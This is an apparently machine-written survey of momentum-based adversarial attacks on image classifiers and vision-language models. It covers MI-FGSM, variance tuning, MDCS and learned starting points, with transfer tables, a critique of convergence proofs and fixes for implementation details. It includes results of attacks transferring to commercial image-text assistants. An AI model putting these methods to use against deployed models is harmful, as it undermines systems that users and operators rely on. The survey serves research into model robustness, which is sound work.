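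Dong and colleagues also attacked several surrogates at once by averaging their class scores, and tested the result on a model they had left out. The next table compares a group of three surrogates, which always includes Inception-ResNet v2, with Inception-ResNet v2 alone.

| Victim | One surrogate, I-FGSM | One surrogate, MI-FGSM | Three surrogates, I-FGSM | Three surrogates, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
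| Inception v3 | 37.8% | 69.8% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 20.8% | 62.1% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 22.8% | 50.6% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

Adding momentum to this one surrogate helped about as much as adding two more surrogates, and doing both helped most. Averaging class scores worked better than averaging probabilities or losses, with 87.9% on Inception v3 compared with 83.3% for probabilities and 81.9% for losses.

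Targeted perturbations transferred much less often. In Dong and colleagues' supplementary experiments, with six surrogates and a bound of 48/255, momentum raised their transfer rate on Inception v3 from 9.0% to 17.6%. The rate stayed below 1% on the adversarially trained models.

The method also did well against models its designers had never seen. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a 2017 contest in which it took first place in both the untargeted and targeted tracks. However, the winning untargeted entry used eight surrogate models, so its success can't be attributed to momentum alone.

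### The decay factor

Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The success rate on each victim model rose until μ was about 1, then fell. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, cite the same best value for MIG, an attack that applies momentum to a different kind of gradient.

Values of μ above 1 give old gradients more weight than new ones. At μ = 2, the weight of every earlier gradient doubles at each iteration. After four iterations the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the first gradient outweighs the other three combined, and this remains true however long the attack runs. If a pixel's normalised gradient has about the same magnitude each time, the first one determines the sign of every step, so ten steps of ε/10 add up to one FGSM step.

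The sweep therefore runs from I-FGSM at μ = 0 to something close to FGSM at μ = 2. Both attacks transfer less often than MI-FGSM with μ = 1. An explanation of momentum has to cover why attacks transfer badly when they rely on the latest gradient and also when they rely on the first one.

### Steadier steps

Dong and colleagues' main explanation is that momentum stabilises the direction of the attack. They measured the cosine similarity of successive perturbations on Inception v3 and found it higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM.

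Momentum would produce some of this stability even if the gradients had nothing in common. If all the gradients had the same L2 length and were at right angles to each other, the running sums after nine and ten iterations with μ = 1 would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, because they share nine gradients. Steadier steps alone are therefore not evidence that the attack has found a better direction.

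Checking whether the gradients agree is more informative. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports that, with momentum, the similarity between gradients rises quickly after the first few iterations and then levels off. It also raises the concern that early steps may do worse because little momentum has built up.

This similarity measures agreement only on the surrogate, but transfer depends on whether the steps also increase the victim's loss. A researcher who has both models could measure that directly by computing the cosine similarity between each step and the victim's gradient at the same image.

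### Longer perturbations

Dong and colleagues also offer the simpler explanation that steadier steps make the perturbation longer in the L2 norm, and that longer perturbations may transfer better. The L-infinity bound allows perturbations of different lengths. For example, a perturbation that moves every pixel value by 16 levels is four times as long as one that moves every value by 4, and both satisfy a bound of 16.

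Steadiness and length are closely tied. With steps of α = ε/T and no clipping, the perturbation δ is the sum of T sign steps, each of length α√N, where N is the number of pixel values. Its squared length is

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 = \alpha^2 N\Big(T + 2\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\Big)$$

where c_ij is the cosine similarity between steps i and j. If all ten steps agree, every value moves by the full 16 levels. If the steps are unrelated and every c_ij is zero, the root-mean-square change is 16/√10, or about 5 levels. Two attacks with the same bound can thus differ in length by a factor of three, and a measurement of steadiness is largely a measurement of length as well.

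Length can't be the whole explanation, because an FGSM perturbation is already about as long as the bound allows, yet MI-FGSM transfers far better.

The experiments with an L2 bound point the same way. There the one-step attack, FGM, moves the image by the full ε, while I-FGM and MI-FGM do so only if all ten of their steps point in the same direction. Dong and colleagues report these rates with Inception v3 as the surrogate:

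| Attack | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 41.0% | 43.1% | 41.3% |
| I-FGM | 39.9% | 36.4% | 27.5% |
| MI-FGM | 67.6% | 66.3% | 56.1% |

Ignoring clipping to valid pixel values, an MI-FGM perturbation is never longer than the FGM one, yet it transfers much better. Length could still explain much of MI-FGM's advantage over I-FGM, however, because MI-FGM's steps are better aligned, which probably makes its perturbations longer.

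Comparing perturbations of equal length would show whether momentum helps by making them longer or by finding a better direction. Under the L2 bound, a researcher could run I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, stretch each finished perturbation to length ε, and test them on the victim model. Under an L-infinity bound, the researcher could instead shrink each MI-FGSM perturbation to the length of the I-FGSM one for the same image. In either test, any advantage MI-FGSM kept would have to come from a better direction. Neither test needs any new gradients. Dong and colleagues didn't report such a test, and later work doesn't seem to have done so either.

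The indirect evidence is mixed. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that newer attacks transfer better but make more visible changes, which fits the length explanation. Yet the method it proposes transfers better than ordinary momentum attacks and is almost as imperceptible. The paper measures imperceptibility by FID, which compares the image features of two sets of pictures and so is only a rough guide to length. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several attacks on image-text models under one L-infinity bound. The two attacks with the longest perturbations were far from the most successful, though the attacks also differed in many other ways.

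### Maxima that only the surrogate has

Dong and colleagues suggest that I-FGSM climbs into small regions near the image where the surrogate is wrong but other models aren't. They call these regions poor local maxima. The maxima are poor only because they don't transfer, since I-FGSM fools the surrogate on every image. They think momentum carries the attack past these maxima.

The explanation comes from an analogy with training. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) compares the perturbation to a model's parameters, the surrogate model to the training data, and the victim model to the test data. A perturbation that works only on the surrogate is then overfitted, and techniques that help models generalise should help perturbations transfer. The analogy suggests what to try, but it doesn't show that perturbations overfit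 in this way or that momentum prevents it. In its favour, I-FGSM transfers worse with more steps, while the transfer of MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, holds up.

Averaging three surrogate models should largely remove maxima that belong to only one of them, so momentum should help less than it does with a single surrogate. For the two Inception victims, the gain from momentum falls by about half, from 32 to 16 points on v3 and from 41 to 20 on v4, though some of that fall may be because success rates are already high and have less room to rise. For ResNet-152, the gain hardly changes, from 28 to 26 points. The three surrogates used against it all belong to the Inception family, so they may share maxima that a ResNet lacks.

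Some attacks search for broad maxima directly. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) maximises the loss that remains after a second, small perturbation has lowered it as much as possible. A narrow peak scores badly because a small shift is enough to leave it. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark in which perturbations from the classifier ResNet-50 fooled another classifier, VGG-16, on 36.5% of images with I-FGSM, 57.9% with MI-FGSM and 87.8% with RAP. This is good evidence that narrow maxima transfer poorly, but weaker evidence that momentum helps by avoiding them, since it might help for some other reason.

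Transfer also depends on how the surrogate was trained. Awad and colleagues varied this while keeping the attack fixed. Ordinary victims averaged 32.88% accuracy under attacks from ordinary surrogates and 26.58% under attacks from adversarially trained ones. The difference was much larger for adversarially trained victims, which averaged 48.09% and 13.16% respectively. Awad and colleagues think adversarial training gives models similar features and therefore shared weaknesses. If so, the maxima an attack finds on an adversarially trained surrogate are less likely to be peculiar to it.

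### Less reliance on curvature

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) offers another explanation, based on interactions between parts of a perturbation. Two parts interact when their joint effect on the model differs from the sum of their separate effects. The paper derives that momentum produces smaller interactions than plain repeated steps.

The main idea is easy to follow for gradient steps without the sign function. Let g be the gradient at the original image and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the image moves. After k steps of size α, the image has moved by about αkg, so the gradient there is about g + αkHg. The plain attack takes step t with the gradient that it finds after t − 1 steps:

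$$\Delta x_t \approx \alpha\left[g + \alpha(t-1)Hg\right]$$

Momentum with μ = 1, rescaled to an average, uses the mean of the gradients found after 0, 1, …, t − 1 steps. The mean of those numbers is (t − 1)/2, so

$$\Delta x_t \approx \alpha\left[g + \alpha\,\frac{t-1}{2}\,Hg\right]$$

Momentum thus halves the curvature term. At the tenth step, the plain attack adds 9αHg to the original gradient and the momentum attack adds 4.5αHg. If curvature varies more between networks than the gradient does, the momentum perturbation should transfer better.

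*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022), a later theoretical paper that covers momentum among other methods, drops the normalisation, the sign function and the clipping to simplify its proof, and maintains that this doesn't harm the analysis. But those operations can reverse the direction in which individual pixels change or hold them at the bound for several iterations, so the result is better read as a tendency than as a proof about MI-FGSM.

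FGSM is also a problem for this explanation. It uses no curvature, so it should transfer best if avoiding curvature were enough. But it also fails on more than a quarter of images on the surrogate, because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide 16 levels away. An attack seems to need some curvature to find a wrong answer, but to transfer badly when it follows one model's curvature too closely. This would explain why the best decay factor lies between the two extremes, but not why it is so close to 1.

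### Nesterov momentum and variance tuning

Later attacks mostly keep the running sum and change what they add to it. Lin and colleagues designed the look-ahead in NI-FGSM to correct the sum one step earlier if the loss has started to fall along the accumulated direction. They expected this to help the attack leave poor maxima faster.

Variance tuning changes the gradient more substantially. Wang and colleagues define the "variance" at an image as the average gradient over nearby images minus the gradient at the image itself, so it is a vector and not a variance in the usual sense:

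$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\!\left[\nabla J(x')\right] - \nabla J(x)$$

Here x′ is a random image near x. The attack adds V to the current gradient before normalising. If V and the current gradient are computed at the same image, the current gradient cancels, leaving only the neighbourhood average. According to *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (2022), V comes from the previous iteration, so the cancellation is only approximate. Either way, the method averages gradients over nearby images as well as over time. An average of gradients is the gradient of an averaged loss, and averaging the loss flattens narrow peaks.

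*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) also averages nearby gradients, but samples them along the previous iteration's direction. Wang and colleagues compared all these attacks on 1,000 images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a bound of 16/255 and ten steps. Of the four victim models, ViT and Swin are vision transformers and the other two are convolutional networks.

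| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Average over 12 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 33.1% |
| NI-FGSM | 66.5% | 38.9% | 15.4% | 29.7% | 35.0% |
| MI-FGSM with variance tuning | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% | 48.8% |
| Enhanced momentum | 84.7% | 64.3% | 25.2% | 53.1% | 50.9% |

The averages here cover seven other ordinary models and five defences. The published averages, such as 38.3% for MI-FGSM and 52.7% with variance tuning, are higher because they include the surrogate.

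Averaging gradients over nearby images improves transfer a lot, particularly to transformers, while Nesterov's look-ahead adds little on most victim models. This fits the idea that narrow maxima hinder transfer. But variance tuning and enhanced momentum compute several gradients per iteration where MI-FGSM computes one, so they use much more compute for the same number of steps.

NI-FGSM's 8.6-point gain on VGG-16 suggests that the benchmark's code doesn't divide by the L1 norm, although its printed formula does. Dividing by the L1 norm would make the look-ahead too short to matter.

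### Estimated future gradients

*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* extends the look-ahead to several steps. The attack computes a universal perturbation from a whole dataset, so successive gradients come from different batches of image-text pairs, and an old gradient may suit the current batch poorly. The attack sums the current gradient, the previous gradient with weight 0.9, and an average of estimated gradients from the next few steps with weight 0.1.

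The following are text-retrieval success rates at R@1 for attacks with no momentum, ordinary momentum and future-aware momentum. All the attacks used CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder as the surrogate and also replaced one word in each text.

| Victim | No momentum | Ordinary momentum | Future-aware momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 67.69% | 71.86% | 76.63% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 39.26% | 59.83% | 61.84% |
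| ALBEF | 34.10% | 36.13% | 40.98% |
| TCL | 48.79% | 49.30% | 52.37% |

Ordinary momentum accounts for nearly all of the gain on the larger CLIP transformer, but on ALBEF and TCL most of it comes from the future gradients. Some of the data look unreliable, because the ordinary-momentum version scores only 35.71% on its own surrogate, far below the other two versions and below its own results on several victim models.

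Looking two steps ahead worked better than looking one step ahead, and four steps did slightly worse than two. The paper attributes the decline to overfitting to the surrogate, but its example is from the surrogate itself, CLIP with ViT-B/16, and overfitting should hurt the other models first. Perhaps the estimates become less accurate further ahead. Computing the extra gradients for two steps also increases training time from 229 to 553 seconds.

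Anyone implementing the method should check the sign of the future term. The paper's equation adds it, while its algorithm subtracts it.

### Patch Momentum

Momentum is more clearly useful when the gradients are noisy. Zhao and colleagues study targeted attacks that compare a random crop of the perturbed image with a crop of a target image at each iteration. They found that gradients from successive crops were nearly orthogonal, even when the crops shared most of their pixels. A vision transformer divides its input into a fixed grid of patches, so even a small shift in the crop changes the contents of every patch, and therefore the gradient. Changing the target crop each time makes the gradients differ even more.

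Zhao and colleagues treat each gradient as the sum of a direction common to all crops and a part specific to one crop. Patch Momentum keeps a decaying average of past gradients, in which the common part builds up and the specific parts partly cancel. If the specific parts are independent, a decay of 0.9 reduces their variance to a nineteenth, as much as averaging 19 crops would. This assumes that the common direction stays the same while the image changes, which is only roughly true.

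The full method also averages several crops within each iteration and uses additional target images with similar content. The ablation removes parts of the method to measure how much each contributes, and these two mattered most overall. Removing momentum clearly lowered success on one victim model and made practically no difference on the other. Patch Momentum also rescales each pixel's update according to the size of its past gradients, and the ablation doesn't separate this effect from that of averaging gradients across iterations.

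Even the clear drop is uncertain, because the ablation used only 100 image pairs and the full method's success rate on the same victim differs between two of the paper's tables by more than the drop. In a separate comparison on three older models, replacing a plain sign update with the MI-FGSM update helped on one and hurt slightly on the other two. Averaging over crops already removes much of the noise that momentum would remove, which may be why so little of the improvement depends on momentum.

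## Choosing the step size, the number of steps and the starting point

The rule α = ε/T, which Dong and colleagues used for their ten-step attacks, leaves part of the bound unused whenever a pixel value changes direction, while longer steps leave room to correct an early mistake. Suppose ε is 16 levels and a pixel value takes two steps down followed by eight up. With steps of 1.6 levels, it ends 9.6 levels above its original value. With steps of 3.2 levels, it first falls 6.4 levels below its original value, then reaches the upper bound on its seventh upward step, and clipping keeps it there.

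In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues found that five attacks, including MI-FGSM, changed pixels by an average of 10 to 11 levels in ten steps under a bound of 16. More than 95% of pixels were still changing from one iteration to the next, so the attacks fell short of the bound because steps cancelled each other. A final change of 10.5 levels corresponds to about eight steps in one direction and two in the other. Zhu and colleagues also report that more than half of the signs were still flipping at the end of the attack. That rate can't hold for the whole run, since two backward steps cause at most four flips across the nine transitions between steps.

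The rule also requires the attacker to fix T in advance. An attack planned for twenty steps has used at most half the bound after ten, so stopping it there gives a much weaker perturbation than an attack planned for ten steps. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* criticises the rule for this reason.

### When more steps reduce transfer

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, tested I-FGSM with different numbers of steps, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Inception v3 as the victim and a bound of 16/255. The success rate fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with twenty. In the same paper, MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, reached 36.3% with ten steps on the same models, slightly below I-FGSM's rate with two.

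Under the rule α = ε/T, which the paper gives for I-FGSM, going from two steps to twenty also shortens each step from 8 levels to 0.8. This probably makes the total perturbation shorter. If the steps were unrelated, the root-mean-square change would fall from 11.3 levels to 3.6. Real steps point in the same direction more often than unrelated ones would, so the difference is smaller, but shorter perturbations may still explain part of the fall in transfer. Repeating the experiment with one fixed α and clipping would help to separate the effect of more steps from that of shorter perturbations.

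Tao, Dai and their co-authors report that MI-FGSM also deteriorates over many steps, though momentum makes it steadier. Dong and colleagues had found that its transfer stayed strong over ten steps. The two findings are compatible because the newer experiment runs for twenty steps and uses a different surrogate. Momentum seems to delay and reduce the decline but not prevent it.

### Why sign steps may not settle

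Like the I-FGSM step, the MI-FGSM step is equivalent to one with a separate step size for each pixel value, here α/|mᵢ|:

$$\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(m_i) = \frac{\alpha}{|m_i|}\; m_i$$

This step size grows as mᵢ shrinks, so it tends to rise near a maximum, where it should be falling.

A loss with one variable shows what goes wrong. Let J(x) = −½(x − 5)², which has its maximum at 5 and a gradient of 5 − x. Without momentum, starting at 0 with α = 2:

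| Iteration | x | Gradient | Equivalent step size | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

From here the attack alternates between 4 and 6 forever. An ordinary gradient step of fixed size η multiplies the distance to the maximum by 1 − η, so it converges for any η between 0 and 2. At η = 2, each step lands equally far on the other side of the maximum. The sign step does the same here because its equivalent η has risen to 2.

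Making α smaller over time cures this oscillation, but the sign function has a second defect, which is that it discards the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. Take

$$J(x_1,x_2) = -|x_1-x_2| - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1+x_2|$$

whose maximum is 0, at the origin. At (3, 1) the gradient is (−1.5, 0.5), so a sign step lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount, and their sum stays at 4. On the other side of the line x₁ = x₂, both signs reverse and the sum still doesn't change. Unless a step lands exactly on that line, the attack can never do better than J = −2, however small its steps become. An ordinary gradient step lowers x₁ by three times as much as it raises x₂, so the sum falls. This loss has sharp creases, and sign methods can converge under stronger assumptions, such as smoothness.

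### MDCS, line by line

Tao, Dai and their co-authors drop the sign function and prevent each pixel's step size from rising. They call the idea monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes, or MDCS, and the version built on MI-FGSM is MDCS-MI. It begins at the original image with m = 0 and a multiplier dᵢ = 1 for every pixel value. The first line of each iteration updates the sum as in MI-FGSM, with β in place of μ. The second line lowers the multiplier if the new momentum calls for it, and otherwise keeps the old one:

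$$d_{t,i} = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{|m_{t+1,i}|},\; d_{t-1,i}\right)$$

The third line places the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix D, which is only notation for multiplying each entry by its own d. The fourth takes the step and projects:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(x_t + \alpha_t\, D_t\, m_{t+1}\right)$$

The projection here weights each pixel value differently when measuring distance, but on a box it is still ordinary clipping because each value can be chosen independently. The paper's expanded formula puts an extra factor of D^(−1/2) inside the clip, which would rescale the image, so an implementation should leave it out.

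Working through the second line from d = 1 shows that the multiplier always equals 1 divided by the largest |mᵢ| so far, or 1 if no |mᵢ| has exceeded 1. A pixel value therefore moves by the full α only when its momentum equals or exceeds its previous record and is at least 1. The following example compares this with the sign step:

| Momentum of one pixel value | Multiplier d | MDCS-MI step | MI-FGSM step |
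|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5α | α |
| 2 | 0.5 | α | α |
| 3 | 0.33 | α | α |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33α | α |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | −0.17α | −α |

When the momentum weakens and reverses, MDCS-MI slows down first, whereas MI-FGSM goes from a full step forward to a full step back.

These numbers are based on entries of m around 1, but the printed algorithm produces much smaller ones. It divides by the L1 norm, so for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels the average entry of the first normalised gradient is about 0.0000066 in size. After ten iterations the absolute values in m add up to at most 10, so a pixel value would need at least a tenth of that total for its multiplier to fall below 1. In practice every multiplier would stay at 1, and the attack would become ordinary momentum ascent with tiny steps. With α = 4.8 levels, a typical setting for this method, ten steps would change the average pixel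 value by less than 0.002 levels, and saving the image would erase the perturbation.

The published success rates therefore can't come from the algorithm exactly as printed. Dividing by the mean absolute value, as Torchattacks does, would bring the entries to around 1 and make the cap meaningful. A much larger starting value for d would also give usable steps. Whether MDCS-MI works depends on the choice of scale, which is harmless in MI-FGSM.

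### What the convergence theorem covers

The theorem for MDCS-MI assumes that the loss is concave on the epsilon ball, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. It also assumes that the gradient's L1 norm stays below some constant M, that α shrinks as γ/√t, and that β shrinks by a constant factor λ at each iteration. Then

$$J(x^*) - J(\bar{x}_T) \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

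where x* is the best point in the ball and x̄ is the average of the images the attack visits. Quadrupling the number of steps thus halves the guaranteed gap. The proof adds up one inequality per iteration, each comparing the distance to x* before and after the step. Because the step sizes never rise, most of these distances cancel in the sum. The final printed inequality omits a division by T in one term, but restoring it gives the stated rate.

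The experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions, because they keep α constant at εγ/T and the algorithm returns the last image instead of the average. The guarantee is also far too loose to be useful for ten steps. Even if the attack does nothing, concavity and the limit on the gradient imply that the gap is at most 2εM. With no momentum and the best possible γ, the theorem's formula improves on this only after about 4N steps, where N is the number of pixel values, or roughly 600,000 steps for a 224 by 224 image.

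It is doubtful that the loss is concave. The paper argues that it is because a successful perturbation raises the loss and the ball is small, but a convex loss, which curves upwards, can also rise within a small ball. Cross-entropy is convex in the input for a linear classifier. It is also convex for a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) wherever the set of active units stays the same, because the network's scores are then linear. In such a network, the loss can curve downwards only where units switch on or off.

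Gradient sizes also suggest that the loss is not concave. Along a straight line, the slope of a concave function never increases, whereas cross-entropy gradients tend to grow as an untargeted attack succeeds. Concavity would be a reasonable approximation if the ball were small enough for the loss to be nearly linear, but then FGSM would be close to optimal and there would be little need to iterate. Dong and colleagues introduced momentum to help attacks escape poor local maxima, which a concave loss does not have. The theorem is a reason to try decreasing step sizes, but experiments are needed to show whether they help.

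### Results with MDCS

On classifiers, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MDCS raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 59.4% to 67.2% on VGG-16 and from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception v3. On two transformers, the gains were only 0.9 and 0.2 points. Adding MDCS to MEF, a stronger attack that uses gradients from nearby images, raised success on Inception v3 from 91.2% to 93.4% but lowered it on the transformer ViT-B from 65.3% to 58.7%.

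A difference in step size weakens the comparison with MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM takes steps of ε/T, while MDCS-MI uses α = εγ/T with γ between 2 and 4, so its longest steps are two to four times as long. In a sweep of γ on Inception v3, the success rate rose until γ was about 2 and then levelled off near 47%, which is higher than the 41.3% in the main comparison even though the models are the same. Step length clearly affects success, so MI-FGSM with α between 2ε/T and 4ε/T would be a fairer baseline.

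The retrieval experiments are more convincing because the baselines there already use longer steps, 2/255 for ten iterations under a bound of 8/255. The paper took three existing attacks on image-text models, SGA, DRA and SA-AET, and replaced only the part that updates the image. These are R@1 success rates for text retrieval on Flickr30k:

| Surrogate and victim | SGA | SGA with MDCS | SA-AET | SA-AET with MDCS |
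|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, tested on TCL | 87.67% | 91.78% | 96.31% | 96.52% |
| ALBEF, tested on CLIP (ViT) | 38.04% | 41.35% | 54.23% | 60.25% |
| CLIP (ViT), tested on ALBEF | 21.58% | 29.30% | 35.97% | 42.34% |
| CLIP (CNN), tested on TCL | 18.34% | 23.92% | 25.18% | 33.40% |

MDCS improved transfer at R@1 in all 72 comparisons (four surrogates, three attacks, three victims and both directions of retrieval), usually by 2 to 8 points. The step sizes may not account for all of these gains. The original attacks use PGD without momentum, so if the replacement was MDCS-MI, it also added momentum.

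The paper's visual question answering experiments used white-box attacks on the image encoders of LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM. The questions came from the TextVQA dataset and were about text in photographs. The table gives the share of correct answers, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. In the rows marked "with OCR", the prompt also contained text that a separate program had read from the image.

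| Model and prompt | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | MDCS-MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, question only | 47.3% | 22.1% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, with OCR | 58.5% | 37.5% | 37.2% | 35.4% |
| PrismVLM, question only | 56.9% | 26.1% | 26.0% | 22.8% |
| PrismVLM, with OCR | 61.9% | 31.4% | 31.6% | 27.0% |

Momentum alone had little effect here, as expected when the attacker has the model's own gradients. MDCS lowered PrismVLM's accuracy by a further 3 to 5 points but changed LLaVA's by less than 2. The paper calls the drop in accuracy an attack success rate, so its 34.1% for PrismVLM means that accuracy fell by 34.1 points, not that 34.1% of answers changed.

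### Other ways to shrink the step

An earlier method, AdaI-FGM, also drops the sign function. In their 2023 paper, Tao and colleagues divided each gradient entry by the root mean square of that entry's current and past values, then shrank the step over time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(x_t + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{t}}\cdot\frac{G_t}{\sqrt{V_t}+\delta_0/\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

V is the entry-by-entry average of the squared gradients so far, and δ₀ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, this raised I-FGSM's success rate on Inception v4 from 21.2% to 45.7% without momentum, slightly above MI-FGSM's 44.0%. Tao and colleagues concluded that adapting the step size can help almost as much as accumulating the direction.

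A simpler explanation, which probably accounts for most of the gain, is that the experiment used longer steps than I-FGSM. At the first iteration V is the square of the current gradient, so nearly every pixel value moves by about α. The experiment set α = 1/16, which is 16 levels if pixels run from 0 to 1 and 8 levels if they run from −1 to 1, while I-FGSM moved by 1.6 levels. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* later tested almost the same method with α = ε/10, and on Inception v3 it scored 21.4% against 20.6% for I-FGSM. The two papers also used different surrogates and bounds.

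The later paper's own method, AdaMI, divides the momentum by a decaying root mean square of its past values. If the old values get no weight, AdaMI reduces to MI-FGSM. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and a bound of 8/255, AdaMI raised success from 36.8% to 38.4% on Inception v3 and from 26.0% to 28.0% on the transformer Swin-T. AdaMI needs no extra gradients, but its perturbations were somewhat more visible, with FID rising from 30.3 to 34.6. According to the paper, MI-FGSM can still do better when T is small, because it takes larger steps.

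Zhu and colleagues keep the sign function but add a decay indicator, which multiplies a pixel's step size by η = 0.94 each time the sign of its momentum entry flips. The multiplier starts at 1/η because the first iteration, which takes the momentum sum from zero to a nonzero value, counts as a flip and brings the multiplier to 1. The decay is mild. After three flips the step is still 83% of α, and after nine it is 57%. When Zhu and colleagues varied η from 0.5 to 1, where 1 means no decay, average success changed by at most about 5 points on ordinary models and 2 on adversarially trained ones. Most of their attack's advantage over MI-FGSM must therefore come from its other component, which uses gradients at nearby images.

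A geometric schedule is simpler still. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, try to make an image-text model give a chosen reply whatever question accompanies the picture. With a fixed step size, their loss fell steadily at first but later fluctuated so much that the attack alternated between success and failure. They therefore set the step size at iteration i to

$$\alpha^{(i)} = \alpha_0\,\gamma^{\,i}$$

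where γ is below 1. The total distance a pixel value can travel is then at most α₀/(1 − γ), however long the attack runs. With α₀ = 1 level and γ = 0.9, for example, it can never move more than 10 levels. The steps of a 1/√t schedule also shrink, but their sum grows without limit. An attacker who chooses geometric decay has to check that α₀/(1 − γ) is large enough to reach the bound.

All these schedules aim to make the attack converge, which clearly helps in a white-box attack like this one, but it is less clear that it helps transfer. Tao, Dai and their co-authors attribute falling transfer to both oscillation and overfitting the surrogate, but an attack that converges better on the surrogate could overfit it more. In the 2023 experiments, AdaMI-FGM, which adds momentum to AdaI-FGM, converged faster than MI-FGSM but fooled one adversarially trained model on 8.8% of images, compared with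 13.7% for MI-FGSM. Tao and colleagues concluded that solving the optimisation problem accurately doesn't guarantee better transfer.

### Random and learned starting points

Some losses for image-text models require a random start, as in PGD. For example, an attack may try to reduce the similarity between the perturbed image's embedding and the original image's embedding. That similarity is at its maximum at the original image, so the gradient there is zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

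A random start also needs longer steps. With α = ε/T, a pixel's perturbation that starts at −ε can reach at most 0. For the attack to be able to reach any point in the ball from any other, αT must be at least 2ε. A random start seems to have little benefit for transfer. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, PGD with a random start fooled Inception v3 on 20.5% of images and Swin-T on 12.2%, compared with 20.6% and 13.5% for I-FGSM.

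A random starting point contains no information about the image or the attacker's goal. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, replace it with the output of a small neural network called SPARK. They study targeted attacks that make a model describe a source image as if it were a chosen target image. SPARK takes both images and refines a perturbation in four passes through the same network, without computing gradients. An existing attack then continues from that perturbation. They trained SPARK on 50,400 pairs of ImageNet images.

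Shahgir and colleagues tested three attacks on six open image-text models, with a bound of 16/255. An attack succeeded if a language model gave the captions of the perturbed image and the target image a similarity score of at least 0.5. After 300 steps the average success rates were:

| Attack | Random start | SPARK start |
|---|---|---|
| PRAFAttack | 61.6% | 69.0% |
| MPCAttack | 48.5% | 59.9% |
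| MAttack-v2 | 50.5% | 65.8% |

The PRAFAttack row best isolates the effect of the starting point, because SPARK was trained on that attack's loss. For the other two attacks, starting from SPARK also adds the benefits of a different loss. With no further steps, SPARK scores 53.4%, more than either of those two attacks reaches after 300 steps from a random start. When Shahgir and colleagues trained SPARK on MPCAttack's loss instead, its score without further steps fell to 41.6%.

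For PRAFAttack, 50 steps from the learned start gave 63.4%, slightly more than 300 steps from a random one. After 600 steps, the learned start reached 70.2% and the random start 66.8%, narrowing the gap from 7.4 points to 3.4. Running the attack longer therefore made up some of the random start's disadvantage, but not all of it. The saving in steps also leaves out the computation needed to train SPARK, which is worthwhile only if the attacker perturbs many images.

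The gains held for pictures from categories absent from SPARK's training data, where PRAFAttack's success rose from 58.8% to 66.6%. They also held for a stronger version of PRAFAttack that uses five surrogate encoders, although SPARK had been trained with three. Starting with SPARK raised that version's average success against GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon from 48.8% to 53.2%.

A learned start doesn't carry over so easily to a smaller bound. When Shahgir and colleagues shrank or clipped SPARK's perturbations from 16/255 to 8/255, at most 5.3% succeeded without further steps. A version trained at 8/255 succeeded 22.1% of the time without further steps, about the same as PRAFAttack from a random start (22.5%). Using that version as the starting point raised PRAFAttack's success rate to 25.4%.

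## Applying the method to text

An image is still an image after a pixel value rises by one level, but text has no such small unit of change. A model splits a sentence into tokens and looks up an embedding for each one. The gradient with respect to those embeddings is easy to compute, but a small step along it produces a vector that doesn't match any token's embedding.

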